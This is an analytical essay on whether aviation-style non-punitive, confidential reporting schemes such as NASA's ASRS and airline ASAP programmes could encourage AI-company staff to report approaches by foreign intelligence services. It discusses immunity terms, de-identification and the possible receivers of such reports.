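# Non-punitive safety reporting in aviation and healthcare as a model for AI staff reporting foreign approaches

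## What a foreign approach is and why staff may keep quiet about it

Under non-punitive reporting, an organisation limits the penalties people can face for what they report or for having reported it. Airlines and hospitals adopted it because pilots and nurses who expect punishment tend to hide their errors, and hazards that go unreported can't be fixed. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential scheme that NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which can fine pilots and suspend their certificates. Companies that build advanced AI now have a reporting problem too, because foreign governments want their technology and can try to get it through staff. A foreign approach is any contact in which a foreign state, or someone acting for it, tries to recruit, question, pay or pressure a member of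 staff. The question is whether the kind of promise that persuaded pilots to report would also persuade an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit.

At least one engineer has reported an approach without any such promise, as far as the public knows. The engineer, who works in Google's AI division, told The New York Times on condition of anonymity that a woman approached him at an Equinox gym in New York in 2026. She said her home town was a little place in California, not far from his own, and she later invited him to lunch close to the hotel where he was staying. He said something "felt off", so he reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of the Times story of 2 December.

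This is about as easy as such a report gets. By his own account he had given nothing away, and his employer had a security team ready to listen. Reporting would have seemed much harder if he had gone to several lunches and talked about his work before he became suspicious.

### AI companies in late 2026

A member of Google's security team told the Times that suspected honey traps, which use romance or sex as a lure, had nearly doubled in a year. That is one person's estimate, and some of the rise may come from staff noticing more because their employers keep warning them. IANS reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security briefings include the story of Russian operatives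 who sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms and then tried other women, and men. Some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. That could backfire, because a man who thinks he will lose his next trip if he reports a flirtation has a new reason not to mention it.

The companies have also hired counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between 200,000 and 500,000 dollars. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that some of Anthropic's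 new staff came from the US intelligence community to fill "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own employees. More people are therefore competent to handle a report, but a nervous engineer may find it hard to tell who takes reports about spies and who looks for spies among the staff.

Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned, in Constantin's paraphrase, that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Companies list risks in such filings whether or not they have occurred, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the pressure seriously but not how often it happens.

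In the most public case of the autumn, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and they have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns internally about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). If employees come to believe that warnings will not be acted on, they have a reason to keep quiet that a promise of leniency will not remove.

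The US government has left much of this to the companies. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House had told national security agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum technology. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to work with willing AI companies and help them vet personnel. US defence contractors, by contrast, must report suspicious contacts, and they filed more than 22,000 such reports in the latest annual count.

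### How an approach escalates

In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, partners in the intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes, published a joint bulletin on how Chinese military intelligence recruits online. Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets* sets the method out in five steps:

1. Recruiters post job advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, posing as consultants or human-resources staff for firms outside China. They rank the applicants by how likely each is to have access to sensitive information.
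2. They interview by video, if at all, and may probe for government contacts.
3. They ask for a trial report on something like international trade.
4. They explain that the client needs more privileged information for further reports. At some point they move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.
5. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report and may offer more for more sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

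China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated", according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. The agencies had mainly government and military personnel in mind, along with anyone else with access to privileged information. Applying the pattern to AI staff is therefore an extrapolation, though not a far-fetched one, since the trial report would just be on, for example, trends in data-centre networking instead of trade.

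Recruiters' methods make it hard for targets to report an approach, or even to recognise one. Recruiters used to write to their targets but now increasingly wait for them to answer an advertisement. An employee who answers one has made the first move, and may have been looking for outside work that the employer would not like. British guidance issued alongside the bulletin cautions that the information recruiters want may not be classified. Canadian guidance accompanying that country's edition of Five Eyes' *Safeguarding our secrets* adds that recruiters may hide who they work for so that the target keeps plausible deniability, which gives the target both an excuse and a reason not to ask.

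By the time targets realise they are dealing with an impostor, they have often already shared something they otherwise would not have, according to a case study in the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*. The agency gives no figure for "often", but if the claim is even roughly right, a reporting scheme that welcomes only people with nothing to confess will miss many of the reports it most needs.

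Romantic approaches seem to work in a similar way. In *How To Avoid Honeypots*, Uriel Epshtein (2026) writes about a woman he met at a European conference in 2023, whom he describes as a Russian agent. Epshtein runs the Renew Democracy Initiative, a group that supports Ukraine. The woman loved his travel stories and wanted to know all about the group's chairman, Garry Kasparov. At first he explained away the warning signs. He had attended a State Department briefing on this danger at 21 and found it funny. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an approach rarely begins with a request for company secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app.

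### Five cases

Foreign approaches run from a nuisance to a crime. Five cases, in rising order of seriousness, cover most of the range.

1. The unsolicited message. A stranger writes to an engineer with a flattering invitation, and the engineer has not replied. In one real campaign, China-linked hackers posed as former US officials and as an Anthropic employee to reach American policy researchers, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reported. Their aim was to break into cloud accounts, but the recipient of such a message cannot know whether the sender wants a password or a friendship.
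2. The drifting consultancy. A researcher writes paid market reports for a small advisory firm. The first covers published work. By the fourth, the client wants to know which training methods her employer has abandoned.
3. Pressure through relatives. Officials visit an engineer's brother abroad, ask what the engineer works on, and suggest that the brother's business would benefit from some help.
4. The small disclosure. An engineer has told a new friend the approximate size of an unreleased model. Days later the friend asks for a document, and the engineer understands what has been going on.
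5. Continuing cooperation. An employee has been passing files for months, for money or out of fear, and wants to stop.

The Google engineer's case is a face-to-face version of the unsolicited message. A more serious case does not mean that the employee is more to blame. The engineer with the brother abroad may have done nothing wrong and still be in more danger than the researcher with the awkward consultancy.

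### What reporting costs and what silence costs

If the engineer who has made the small disclosure reports it, she could lose her job or her access to the systems she needs to do it. If her employer sponsors her visa, dismissal could also end her right to stay in the country. A prosecutor might investigate her, and if she has family within the foreign state's reach, its officers might punish them. Staying silent is also risky, because the company or the government may find out later, and meanwhile the recruiter has leverage over her and will probably use it.

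In the simplest model she compares two expected costs and reports if

$$\sum_i r_i L_i < dD + eE$$

On the left, $L_i$ is how bad each possible loss from reporting would be (job, access, visa, prosecution, harm to relatives), and $r_i$ is how likely she thinks that loss is. On the right, $d$ is the chance that someone discovers the contact later, and $D$ is the damage if they do, including the consequences of having hidden it. The chance that staying silent leads to deeper involvement is $e$, and $E$ is the resulting harm.

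Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employee counts losing her job as 100 units of harm and temporarily losing access as 10. She sees a 30 per cent chance of dismissal and a 50 per cent chance of losing access if she reports, so the expected harm is 30 plus 5, or 35. If she stays silent, she sees a 10 per cent chance of discovery, with a harm of 150, and a 5 per cent chance of deeper entanglement, with a harm of 300. That comes to 15 plus 15, or 30, so she says nothing. If a promise from her employer convinces her that the chance of dismissal is only 10 per cent, the expected harm from reporting falls to 15, and she goes to the security team.

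The probabilities in this comparison are her own estimates, so a generous policy won't change them if she hasn't read it or doesn't trust it. Timing also discourages reporting, since the trouble of reporting would come this week, while the harm from staying silent may never come. The comparison also leaves out benefits to other people, such as the next colleague to meet the same woman, whom the Google engineer's report may have protected. This is one argument for an employer to make reporting less burdensome for staff than strict fairness would require.

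The balance between reasons to stay silent and reasons to report varies from case to case. When an employee receives an unsolicited message, both are weak, and mere bother or embarrassment may decide the matter. When relatives are under pressure, the strongest reason to stay silent may be one that no employer can do much about. For an employee who has cooperated for months, the risk of prosecution far outweighs every other reason to stay silent, and reporting can no longer prevent entanglement because it has already happened.

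Foreign nationals have particular reason to worry about losing access. In June 2026, a US export-control order shut Anthropic's non-American employees out of two of the company's models, according to the investor newsletter Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Official warnings may not reassure anyone either. In their bulletin, the Five Eyes agencies urge people who think they are targets to contact their corporate security office, but also note that people who went along with such recruiters have faced prosecution and lost jobs and security clearances. The agencies do not say whether coming forward early would have made a difference.

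### The terms for what a reporter can be promised

People use "immunity" loosely for very different protections. If a pilot strays into closed airspace and reports it, full immunity means the regulator gives up its power to punish him for the act. Under a waiver of sanction, which is narrower, the regulator may still investigate and put a violation on his record, but it imposes no fine or suspension. Under a use bar, the regulator promises only that it will not use his report as evidence against him. It can still prove the violation from radar tracks and penalise him, so a use bar on its own gives little protection to someone who has left other evidence, such as an engineer whose messages sit on a company server.

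A report can be confidential or anonymous. The receiver of a confidential report knows who made it and promises not to tell others. The receiver can call the reporter with questions and later remove identifying details, a step known as de-identification. With an anonymous report, the receiver never learns the reporter's name. Anonymity feels safer to the reporter, but a security team that hears only about a suspicious woman at some gym cannot examine the right phone or advise the right person, and the reporter may struggle to prove later that he came forward.

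Just culture is a policy of deciding how to respond to unsafe acts by the kind of conduct involved. Hospital managers who follow it don't punish a nurse who picks up the wrong one of two near-identical vials. They coach a nurse who habitually skips a barcode check to save time, and they punish one who comes to work drunk.

### Honest mistakes and other people's deliberate acts

Aviation and hospital reporting schemes were designed for honest mistakes. A foreign approach is a deliberate act by someone else, so employees who report an unsolicited message have made no mistake. They fear coming under suspicion, and a promise not to punish mistakes does not address that fear.

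Unlike a badly lit taxiway, a recruiter who learns of a report can respond by dropping the contact, changing names or turning to the brother abroad. Recruiters also try to keep their targets quiet, and O'Neill lists encouragement to keep secrets among the warning signs.

Just culture also depends on sorting conduct by how blameworthy it is. The researcher with the drifting consultancy made small misjudgements, each fairly innocent, in a sequence that somebody else designed. An airline investigator would probably call her first report to the client an honest error and her third a risky habit. If she works out who the client is and sends a fifth anyway, she is acting as deliberately as the recruiter.

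## Choosing who receives the report

An employee who wants to report a foreign approach may care as much about who receives the report as about what the recipient promises. The FAA learned this in 1975, when it offered pilots leniency in return for reports and made itself the recipient.

### Why the FAA handed its programme to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through a storm towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, went down to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountain ridge. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

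Accounts differ on whether United told anyone else. According to the timeline in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the airline shared the incident only inside the company. But Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, said in an interview for *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, that United had told the FAA its crews found the clearances confusing. She said the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". If she is right, the warning reached the FAA, but nobody there was responsible for passing it on. AI companies could have the same problem if one of them spotted a recruiter who then approached an engineer at another.

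The FAA launched its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in spring 1975 and promised not to discipline people who reported incidents promptly, except for crimes, accidents and reckless or wilful conduct. William Reynard, an earlier ASRS director, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon had misgivings about a regulator that both collected such sensitive reports and enforced the rules. According to Connell, the programme received no reports in six months. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not be the recipient and proposed NASA, which researches aviation but can't punish pilots. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month in its early days.

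This is close to a natural experiment, since the FAA offered leniency both before and after the receiver changed, but it isn't a clean one. NASA also redesigned how reports were handled, and Connell says the FAA's deputy administrator insisted on strong immunity incentives. The figure of zero reports also comes from Connell, who joined NASA some years after the events. Still, both directors say the receiver was changed because pilots would not confess to the agency that could punish them.

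### How NASA handles a report

The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular that shares its name with the 1975 programme. Together with NASA's own procedures, they take a report through seven steps:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. The top section, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened.
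2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Staff check whether it describes a crime or an accident, and if so they forward it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. Two analysts read each remaining report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. Most analysts have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics. They combine reports of the same event.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. The rules forbid analysts to check the story with anyone else.
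5. NASA returns the stamped strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. The strip serves as a receipt, which a pilot needs in order to claim the FAA's waiver of sanction.
6. Analysts delete names, airlines, aircraft numbers and any other clue to who was involved. In the published versions many incidents take place at "Airport ZZZ", which has become a joke among pilots.
7. If the report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever is in a position to fix it. Analysts choose some reports for a public database (about 7 per cent of the total in 2018), and NASA destroys the originals.

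Returning the strip turns a confidential report into something close to an anonymous one. For the first few days, NASA knows who the pilot is and can call him with questions. After that, it could not name him even if a court ordered it to, and only he has proof that he reported. This protects him better than a promise of silence, because he doesn't have to rely on NASA's future staff to keep his name secret.

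NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but an alert is sometimes enough to get it fixed. When mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert dazzled pilots, the pilots reported the glare to ASRS, which issued an alert. The reports also reached the California Energy Commission, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it counted only 8,846 in February 2026. In 2018 about 42 per cent of reports did not involve an infraction, according to AOPA. Filing a report therefore doesn't mark a pilot as a rule-breaker, which protects those who did break a rule. An AI company could get the same benefit by inviting staff to report every odd LinkedIn message through the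 same channel it wants a frightened engineer to use.

The FAA stated in 2021 that confidentiality had not been breached under NASA's management, and Connell made the same claim in 2018. Both agencies have an interest in saying so. But a pilot who lost his certificate because NASA leaked his name would probably have complained loudly, with his union's support, so the long absence of any known case is fairly good evidence for the claim. It is weaker evidence that ASRS would resist a determined thief, since foreign intelligence services have little use for the name of a pilot who drifted off his assigned altitude.

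### Most reports now go to the employer first

Current figures suggest that people will confess to their employer as well as to an outsider. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the burden of its forms, estimates that 107,100 ASRS reports a year arrive through airlines, compared with 18,660 filed on NASA's website and 240 on paper. So about 85 per cent of reports go to the reporter's employer, which sends NASA a copy of selected details. In the same filing, NASA attributes the public's trust to reporters coming directly to it instead of to an employer or regulator, although most no longer do.

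Air traffic controllers are an even more striking case, because most of them work for the FAA. In the years after 2008, the FAA and the controllers' unions introduced an in-house scheme that forwarded copies of reports to NASA. Controllers had previously supplied about 1 per cent of ASRS reports. In 2010 and 2011, their share rose to about 10 per cent, including the forwarded copies, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Controllers were evidently willing to tell the FAA far more than they had told NASA, once their union had helped write the terms.

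Employees will report to an employer, or even to a regulator, if someone who represents them helps decide what happens next. Airlines give pilots that assurance through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which each airline runs under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. American Airlines started the first in 1994. By March 2021 there were 767 such programmes at 262 operators, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021).

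### The ASAP committee

An ASAP report goes to a manager at the airline, who passes it to a review committee made up of one representative from company management, one from the union or other employee group, and one FAA inspector. The committee decides whether to accept the report into the programme and how to address the problem, for example by retraining the pilot or rewriting a checklist. Unlike NASA's analysts, its members can interview people and investigate. If they accept the report and the pilot completes any retraining, the FAA takes no action against the pilot.

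The committee decides by consensus. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), each member has a range of outcomes they could accept, and the decision has to fall within all three ranges, even if it isn't every member's first choice. Suppose the company would accept anything from a classroom course to a month of retraining, the union would accept up to two simulator sessions, and the FAA would require at least one. One or two sessions would satisfy all of them. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides alone whether to accept the report, so the regulator that pilots refused to confess to in 1975 still makes the final decision, though it has to hear the union first.

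ASAP treats a report as "sole-source" when all the available evidence of the event comes from it. A report from a mechanic who isn't sure he tightened a bolt is sole-source, but one from a pilot who strayed off course in view of radar is not, because the FAA would have known anyway. The committee can hold lateness against a report if the event was already known, but not if the report is sole-source. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a 2015 FAA legal opinion confirmed that an airline can still discipline a pilot for anything it learned independently, even if the committee has accepted his report.

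Sole-source reports are the main reason to have such a scheme. *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, an American Institutes for Research study for the FAA, found that much of what employees report through ASAP would otherwise remain unknown. Sole-source reports are also the hardest to check. According to the *Report on FAA's Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2012), about half of the event reports in the controllers' scheme concerned events the FAA had not known about, and the FAA accepted these reports without verifying their accuracy.

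The airline keeps the records, which has caused legal problems. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Kentucky in 2006 and 49 people died, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's ASAP reports. He ruled that Congress could have protected them but never had. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) cites an estimate that about 98 per cent of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The estimate comes partly from the magazine's publisher, which was campaigning for legal protection, and the article doesn't explain its basis. The FAA is still adding protections. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order the agency issued in October 2026 to shield certain safety information that industry groups share.

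People who handle confidential reports can also leak them. In January 2006 a mechanic died in El Paso while looking for an oil leak on a running engine, and the pilots reported the accident to their airline's ASAP within a day. The program's committee accepted the report, but an FAA inspector thought this was wrong and complained to the Department of Transportation's confidential hotline. The FAA's member of the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, then passed information about the complaint to the company, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). When the auditors tried to check whether other airlines had accepted reports of accidents, the confidentiality rules prevented them from seeing the data. A company that promises its staff secrecy will have similar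 trouble proving to outsiders that its scheme works.

### What changes with a recruiter

ASRS can discard a reporter's name because the hazard will usually still be there and other pilots will report it too. Counterintelligence staff can do little without knowing who the target is, and they need to be able to reach her again because an approach unfolds over weeks or months. If they returned her name after five days, they would lose touch with her just as the client asked for the fourth report. They also couldn't protect her, or vouch for her if a different investigation later turned up the same contact.

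They also have to check the story with other people, which NASA's analysts are not allowed to do. A mistaken report about a colleague's girlfriend could end two careers, which is much worse than sending an electrician to check a working runway light. A foreign intelligence service might also plant false reports to cast suspicion on a talented engineer or to learn how the security team reacts.

**De-identification.** It works well in aviation partly because there are so many pilots. If the clues in a report are independent of each other, the number of people who fit all of them is roughly

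$$m = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where $N$ is the number of people who could have written the report and each $p$ is the share of them who fit one clue. Take some invented numbers. Of 60,000 airline pilots, a fifth fly a certain type of aircraft and a tenth of those landed at a certain airport that month, which leaves 1,200 candidates. An AI company has 4,000 staff. One in 20 works on training infrastructure, one in 25 of those went to a conference in Singapore, and one in 10 of those has family in the country concerned. That leaves 0.8 of a person. Anyone in the company who reads those three facts can probably work out who she is, and deleting them would leave little worth reading.

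Even perfect de-identification would not hide the engineer from the recruiter who approached her. If a company describes the woman at the gym in a warning to all its staff, and the warning leaks, the woman will know which engineer reported her. A company would therefore have to make its warnings vaguer, delay them, or wait until several people had reported the same method.

A list of people whom a foreign service has approached, with notes on what they gave away and which relatives officials have visited, would be valuable to that service. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks for much of the federal government, disclosed that hackers had stolen its vetting files on millions of people. American officials suspected China. Applicants for security clearances have to report foreign contacts, relatives abroad, debts and drug use, and the files also included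 details of spouses and others who had never applied for a clearance. The government had gathered this information partly to work out whom a foreign power could put pressure on, and whoever stole it could use it for the same purpose.

An AI company's files would be far smaller but more revealing. A foreign service that stole them would also learn which of its recruiters the company had noticed and which it had missed. NASA guards against theft by keeping nothing worth stealing, and a company can copy this only in part. It could store names separately from narratives, keep both off its ordinary network and delete a name when the case closes. But if it deletes names quickly, it may fail to notice when the same recruiter returns to the same engineer two years later under an alias. Airlines keep ASAP safety information for at least two years so they can tell whether their fixes worked.

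The people who handle the files matter as well. In 2018 the ASRS staff were 28 employees of a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and young pilots studying at San Jose State University did some of the initial screening. That is sensible for reports about altitude errors, but anyone who reads reports of foreign approaches also becomes a target for recruitment, so a company should want few, well-vetted readers.

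The ASAP committee is better placed than ASRS to follow up on a report, since its members can know who the reporter is. But it is less secret, because three organisations sit on it, and it can be slow. In the El Paso case, the FAA's member first saw the pilots' report at a meeting seven days after the accident. Most engineers at AI companies have no union to represent them on such a committee, and there is no AI regulator like the FAA to represent the government. An FBI agent could take the government's place, but engineers might trust the FBI as little as pilots trusted the FAA in 1975.

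The idea of a sole-source report carries over better. When the Google engineer told his employer about the woman at the gym, his report may have been the only evidence the company had. The engineer who told a new friend the size of an unreleased model is a harder case, because her messages may be on a company server where nobody has looked. Under the FAA's definition, a report is sole-source if the evidence traces back to it, so hers would still qualify if investigators pulled the server logs because she came forward. To apply this rule, the receiver must show what the company knew before she spoke. A security team that already monitors staff will have trouble proving that, and she has no way to check. An outside receiver could give her a dated receipt, as NASA does, which would at least establish when she came forward.

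### Four possible receivers

An AI company could send reports to its own security team, an ombudsman or outside lawyer, a body shared with other companies, or a government agency. These recipients differ most in what they can do after an employee makes a report.

| Receiver | Can it examine company devices and logs? | Can it keep the name from her managers? | Can it link approaches at different companies? | Can it act against the recruiter? |
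|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company security | Yes | Only if company rules allow it | Only if rivals share information | It can block accounts and bar visitors |
| Ombudsman or outside lawyer | No | Yes, within legal limits | No | No |
| Shared body | No | Yes | Yes, among its members | No |
| Government agency | With consent or a court order | Usually, unless a case goes to court | Yes | Yes |

**Company security** can do the most on the first day. It can secure the employee's accounts, check whether anything has been taken and warn colleagues who are going to the same conference. The Five Eyes agencies tell people to report to company security, and doing so worked at Google. But the security team answers to the employer, who can dismiss her, and it may also monitor staff. It can't help a brother abroad, and its files may end up in court, as Comair's did.

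**An ombudsman or outside lawyer** can listen before the employee decides whether to give her name to anyone else. An ombudsman is a neutral official who hears staff problems in confidence and doesn't report to their managers. Either could play part of NASA's role by dating the report, helping her work out what matters and passing on a version without her name. That would suit the researcher with the drifting consultancy, who mostly needs to ask whether her client looks suspicious. However, the confidentiality is limited. If the company hires the lawyer, he normally represents the company, which can choose to disclose what she said, and US courts have not generally given ombudsmen the protection that lawyers have. Only her own lawyer would owe loyalty to her. None of these people can investigate a recruiter, and if she needs help that evening, they will have to persuade her to talk to someone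 who can.

**A shared body** comes closest to the original ASRS and best addresses the failure that preceded the TWA crash. If a fake consultancy writes to one engineer at each of five companies, a shared body can see a campaign where each company's security team would see only a nuisance. Reynard similarly notes that reports that seem trivial alone can reveal a real problem when analysts put them together. Pooling helps only a little with anonymity, since five companies of the size in the example above would raise the number of people who fit the description from 0.8 to 4.

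Aviation has partial models for sharing a reporting programme. Small operators can have an outside organisation, such as the Air Charter Safety Foundation, administer their ASAP for them. The FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026) has, since January 2026, also allowed a corporation to cover all its subsidiaries with a single agreement while each keeps its own review committee. Rival AI companies could likewise adopt common terms and leave each investigation to the company concerned. Money need not be an obstacle, since NASA pays its contractor about 3 million dollars a year to process over 100,000 ASRS reports. It would be harder to get competitors to trust a shared body with embarrassing details, and to protect those details when a thief could get them all by breaking into one place.

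**A government agency** knows things that no company does. It may already have a file on the woman at the gym, and it is the only one of the four that can arrest her, expel her or watch whom she meets next. It may also be the only one that could help a relative abroad, although often it won't be able to do much. But a counterintelligence agency has many of the drawbacks that pilots saw in the FAA, and the employee reporting may fear prison rather than a suspended certificate. The FBI investigates federal crimes as well as catching spies. Britain's MI5 has no power of arrest, which may make it slightly easier to talk to, though it works closely with police who have that power. An employee on a visa may not want to discuss her family with any part of the government that decides whether she can stay. The agency may also tell her and her employer very little about what it finds, so they may never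 learn whether the report was useful.

A company can choose more than one of these recipients, since airline pilots already file a single report that reaches both their employer and NASA. The unsolicited message should go to company security, because speed matters more than secrecy in that case. Security can send the sender's details to a shared body without naming the engineer. The employee whose brother has had a visit from officials needs someone who can contact the government for her, ideally without telling her manager. The engineer who made the small disclosure may talk only if she can start with someone outside the security team, but the company should want her to talk to security within a day or so, before her friend asks again for the document. The employee who has passed files for months should first call his own lawyer, because he most needs a promise from a prosecutor.

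## Deciding what to promise and who must sign it

NASA promises secrecy and leaves leniency to the FAA, because it has no power to punish pilots itself. Reynard writes that NASA has stayed an observer in disputes about immunity. An AI company can promise some secrecy and some leniency, but only for penalties it controls, and other people control several of the penalties its staff fear most.

### The FAA's two promises

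The FAA's bar on using reports filed with NASA also covers any information derived from them. The rule appears in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's current guide to the programme, and in a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25. It has no filing deadline and protects pilots regardless of their records.

The waiver of sanction spares a pilot the penalty but not the finding of violation. To qualify, he must prove, with NASA's stamped strip, that he sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he became aware of it or should have. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found him in violation in the previous five years. Both promises exclude crimes and accidents.

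The waiver is the weaker promise legally. It appears only in the circular, which the FAA says doesn't have the force of law. It also covers only fines and suspensions, so a pilot can't rely on it if the FAA decides he is unfit to fly and revokes his certificate.

Suppose a pilot has clearance to climb to 10,000 feet, mishears it and levels off at 10,600. Three days later he files a report with NASA admitting that he was chatting with his co-pilot at the time.

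**Only the report reveals the mistake.** NASA doesn't tell the FAA who filed it. If the report reached the FAA anyway, the use bar would stop the agency from acting on it. He doesn't need the waiver because the FAA has no case against him, so it wouldn't matter if the FAA had found him in violation two years earlier.

**Radar also shows the mistake.** The use bar keeps his admission about the chatting out of the case, but the FAA can prove the violation without it, so he needs the waiver. If he produces his strip and has a clean record, the FAA can find that he broke the rule but can't fine or suspend him. If it had found another violation two years earlier, he would face the normal penalty. The new finding will count against him for the next five years, so he can file as many reports as he likes but can expect to benefit from the waiver only about once every five years.

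### The same promises for an engineer

Suppose the engineer who told a new friend the approximate size of an unreleased model realizes that the friendship was a foreign approach and reports it four days later.

If she mentioned the figure over dinner, the company would know only from her report. A use bar would stop the company from disciplining her based on that report. But the FAA never sees a pilot's report, whereas her company has read hers, and she would struggle to prove that a poor performance review six months later had nothing to do with it. The company can make its promise more credible by keeping the people who read such reports away from decisions about pay and promotion.

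If she typed the figure in a message on her work laptop and monitoring software flagged it before she came forward, she needs a waiver, as the pilot did after radar caught him.

If nobody looks at the message until her report prompts a search, the outcome depends on whether the company's promise extends, like the FAA's, to information derived from the report. Her expected harm from reporting is roughly

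$$H = q \times s \times L + A$$

where $q$ is the chance that the company has evidence it is free to use, $s$ is the chance that it would dismiss her on that evidence, $L$ is the harm of dismissal and $A$ is the expected harm from losing access.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, $s$ was 30 per cent, $L$ was 100 and $A$ was 5, and staying silent had an expected harm of 30. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that her messages contain proof. If the company promises only not to use the words of her report, reporting has an expected harm of 27 plus 5, or 32, so she stays silent. If it also promises not to use anything it finds because of her report, only independent evidence can count against her. If she puts the chance of such evidence at 10 per cent, the expected harm of reporting falls to 3 plus 5, or 8, so she reports. A waiver would remove most of the remaining 3.

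As with a sole-source report, the company would have to show where its evidence came from. American criminal law already requires this when a court compels a witness to testify under immunity. Prosecutors who later charge him must prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

The 10-day deadline needs a different starting point. A deadline is as useful in a company as in aviation, because it stops people from keeping quiet until they think someone is about to catch them. But a pilot usually learns of an altitude error within minutes, whereas recruiters work hard to keep their targets from realising what is happening. If the clock starts when the researcher with the drifting consultancy "should have been aware", a hostile manager can argue that the second odd question should have alerted her. Starting it when she actually realised would be fairer, though harder to check.

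The five-year condition is easier to adopt, provided the company copies the FAA's rule exactly and counts earlier findings of violation, not earlier reports. Someone who reports three approaches in a year may simply have a job that interests foreign governments.

### How the FAA narrowed its promise in 1979

The FAA's original 1976 terms offered much more. One report filed within five days protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who hadn't reported it. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported a particular incident. If someone had, or if the FAA didn't ask in time, it couldn't discipline anyone, except in cases such as reckless flying.

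In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end what he called "blanket immunity" by dropping the waiver, while keeping the secrecy and the use bar. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes the dispute that followed. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. He said at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. In his view NASA had proved that it could keep names secret, so reporters no longer needed the waiver. He also thought the FAA could do without some reports, because it already knew about most of the problems they described.

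Pilots, controllers and business aviation groups objected. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA hadn't queried NASA within 45 days. He found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40 per cent. John Winant, chairman of the programme's advisory committee, cited a study of about 3,300 queries the FAA sent to NASA in 1978. Only 175 matched a report, and the waiver didn't apply in 21 of those, although FAA staff apparently hadn't realised it.

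Bond's figures and Winant's are compatible, because the waiver could block a quarter of the cases against airline pilots and still affect only about 5 per cent of the FAA's queries. Burton's figures weaken Bond's argument more, because they suggest that the FAA could have recovered many of its lost cases by improving its paperwork.

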